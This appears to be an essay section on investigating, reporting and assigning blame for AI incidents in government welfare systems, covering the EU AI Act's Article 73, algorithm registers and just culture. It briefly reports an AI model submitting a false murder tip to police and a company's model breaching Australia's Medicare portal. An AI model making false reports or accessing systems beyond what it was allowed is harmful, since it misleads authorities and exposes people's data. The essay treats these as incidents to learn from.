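No country appears to have a permanent board that investigates AI accidents in every sector, though transport boards investigate those involving AI in vehicles. The Dutch Safety Board has a wider remit, and in 2021 it reported on security flaws in software from the company Citrix, so it could probably investigate a welfare benefits algorithm. The United States set up a Cyber Safety Review Board in 2022 to study major computer break-ins, but the government dismissed its members in January 2025. Investigations of welfare scandals have usually had to wait for a special inquiry. Australia's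 royal commission reported on Robodebt in 2023, eight years after the scheme began.

### Reporting incidents

Investigators can't examine an incident until they hear about it. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, published *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (2025) to help make reports from different countries comparable. It collected 88 criteria for describing an incident and reduced them to 29. Seven are mandatory for anyone who uses the framework, including a description of what happened, but no country has to use it.

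Under *Article 73* of the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident to the national authority within 15 days of becoming aware of it. The limit is 10 days if somebody has died, and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must also investigate, and must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could hide the causes. The Commission was supposed to issue guidance by August 2025, and published a draft that September, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). The draft, which circulated in Italy as *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), is meant to match the OECD's framework where possible. It doesn't cover the separate duty of developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office.

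Article 73, on incident reporting, has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but only to high-risk systems, and the July amendment postponed the rules that define them. Those rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as judging benefit claims, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The law firm Pinsent Masons had listed incident reporting among the high-risk duties that legislators planned to delay, so December 2027 is the realistic starting date. Public authorities that already use a system by then have until 2 August 2030 to comply, unless its design changes significantly.

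A deadline that runs from awareness does not limit how long an incident can go undetected, as the false tip to the Philadelphia police illustrates. The police complained of a "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident", according to TechRadar's *Anthropic's AI submitted a false tip-off about an unsolved murder*. The dates in CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* show that Anthropic told the police nine days after discovering the tip. Article 73 does not apply to this case, but nine days would have met its usual deadline. A stricter reporting limit could have cut at most nine days from the 81-day delay, while better monitoring could have cut most of the rest.

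Article 73 would not normally cover a near miss like this tip, which ended up as spam, although near misses let organisations learn about hazards before they cause harm. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which examines nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries, discusses near misses and using voluntary channels alongside compulsory ones. An office could require reports of every wrongly stopped payment and invite staff to report errors they caught just before a payment was stopped.

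*Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) finds no working criteria for when an AI incident should be escalated beyond one country, and proposes some. The breach of Australia's Medicare portal by an American company's model shows why governments might want such criteria.

According to Dobbe, people don't use reporting systems if the form is confusing, if nothing happens afterwards, or if they fear that somebody will use the report against them.

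### Algorithm registers

A register is a public list of the algorithms a government uses. The municipality that uses Avola, the rule-based welfare tool, lists 18 systems in use and two it has retired, and marks each as high or low risk. De Troya and colleagues found that the Avola entry describes the data, the caseworker's role, the laws the software applies and how to complain. Entries under Britain's version, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, should include a short description for the public and a longer record of who is responsible, how the tool affects decisions, what data it uses and what the risks are.

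The Dutch and British registers of government AI have both had trouble getting entries. In 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit found that only 5% of the AI systems it had counted were in the national register. A year later the Dutch cabinet conceded that progress was still insufficient and that high-risk uses therefore lacked adequate oversight, according to PONT Data&Privacy's *Room letter with cabinet response to report AI and Algorithm Risks Netherlands* (2025). Britain made its recording standard compulsory for central government departments in 2024, but a parliamentary committee counted only 33 published records in January 2025.

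Even a complete register may not provide useful feedback. Rotterdam's Court of Auditors concluded that it was unclear whom the city's register was meant to inform. De Troya and colleagues report that auditors and researchers have found such registers either too short on detail to be useful or too technical for citizens. Some critics would rather write them for watchdogs and supervisors, who can understand more detail and have time to pursue it. That seems right for finding hazards, because an ombudsman can compare 50 complaints with what the municipality has published, whereas a claimant wants to know why a payment stopped.

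The register may be more useful to the people who fill it in. Nieuwenhuizen (2025, cited in de Troya et al.) found that having to complete entries had a "disciplinary effect" on organisations, which took stock of their algorithms, identified risks and checked that safeguards were in place. Nieuwenhuizen calls this a "meaningful box-ticking exercise". The effect will probably fade if the office fills in the form only once. Amsterdam's entry for Smart Check, for example, still included a claim of greater accuracy long after the pilot had failed. Requiring the office to review its entry after every vendor update and every audit would help it detect drift.

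### Blame and silence

All these channels depend on people being willing to report their own mistakes. Suppose an official in the benefits office realises that she has confirmed 30 flags without opening the files. She may lose her job if she reports this, and probably nobody will find out if she doesn't, because few claimants appeal. If the office punishes her for reporting it, the 30 decisions will be corrected, but other officials will learn to keep quiet about their own mistakes.

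Leveson calls blame "the enemy of safety". Kroll and colleagues describe companies where staff learn to hide problems, and mention that a senior Meta executive named her conference room "Only Good News". People also tend to blame whoever was closest to the accident. Kroll and colleagues borrow the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed for a failure of the whole system, such as the driver of Uber's test car.

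The safety researcher and pilot Sidney Dekker proposes a "just culture", in which people can report mistakes safely but still have to answer for their conduct. Dobbe summarises three steps for setting one up. First, the organisation designs a process for handling mishaps that is separate from performance reviews. As part of this process, it explains how it reaches judgements and lets people appeal against them. Second, it decides who takes part, including people who know the work. Third, it decides who chooses these participants, so that managers don't appoint a panel that suits them. In the benefits office, the official's colleagues would help to judge whether she had been reckless or had done what everybody did after the budget cut.

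Dobbe cites aviation and healthcare as evidence that such programmes work, but gives no figures for how much they reduce harm. Aviation's well-known safety culture also did not prevent the Boeing 737 MAX crashes.

### What the state owes the people it harmed

A serious objection from public law is that when a benefits office breaks the law, the people it harmed are owed a correction, compensation and an account of who decided what. An inquiry that concludes "the system failed" can let officials and ministers who ignored warnings escape blame, and a confidential learning process may deny victims the evidence they need in court.

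The Dutch scandal shows that this worry is realistic. The cabinet resigned over it in January 2021, but that same month prosecutors decided not to open a criminal investigation into the tax authority, partly because the state is immune from prosecution. Parents who had repaid thousands of euros over a missing receipt could reasonably feel that the authority had held them to a stricter standard than it was held to itself.

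Aviation deals with the conflict by separating accident investigation from decisions about blame. An international convention makes preventing accidents the sole purpose of an investigation, and leaves blame and liability to other proceedings. US law keeps NTSB's conclusions about the cause out of lawsuits for damages. Pilots can report their mistakes to NASA, which does not regulate them and removes their names from the reports. The regulator generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reports it within ten days, but not if it involved a crime or an accident. Separating the two tasks doesn't ensure that blame reaches the right people. In the Tempe case, NTSB criticised Uber's whole safety organisation, but prosecutors charged only the driver.

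Public organisations could adopt some of this separation between investigating a failure and disciplining individuals. Australia's inquiry into Robodebt, an automated debt-recovery scheme, came close to doing so. The royal commission published its account of the scheme and put its referrals of individuals in a sealed chapter, for other bodies to pursue. In 2024 the public service commission found that 12 current and former officials had broken the code of conduct 97 times.

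The comparison with aviation is limited in two ways. First, a pilot shares the danger with the passengers, while an official who wrongly stops a benefit still gets paid and so has less personal reason to report. Second, airlines must compensate injured passengers up to a fixed sum without proof of fault, but benefit claimants usually get their money back only if somebody establishes that the decision was wrong, and the official's confidential report may be the only evidence.

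An office could therefore keep the name of the person who reports a mistake confidential, but it would still have to disclose and correct the mistake. If the official reports her 30 unopened files, the office would have to review all 30, restore any payment it had wrongly stopped and tell the claimants why. The protection should cover honest mistakes by people doing the work, but not a manager who saw the share of rejected flags fall for a year and did nothing, or a minister who had been told that the scheme was unlawful.
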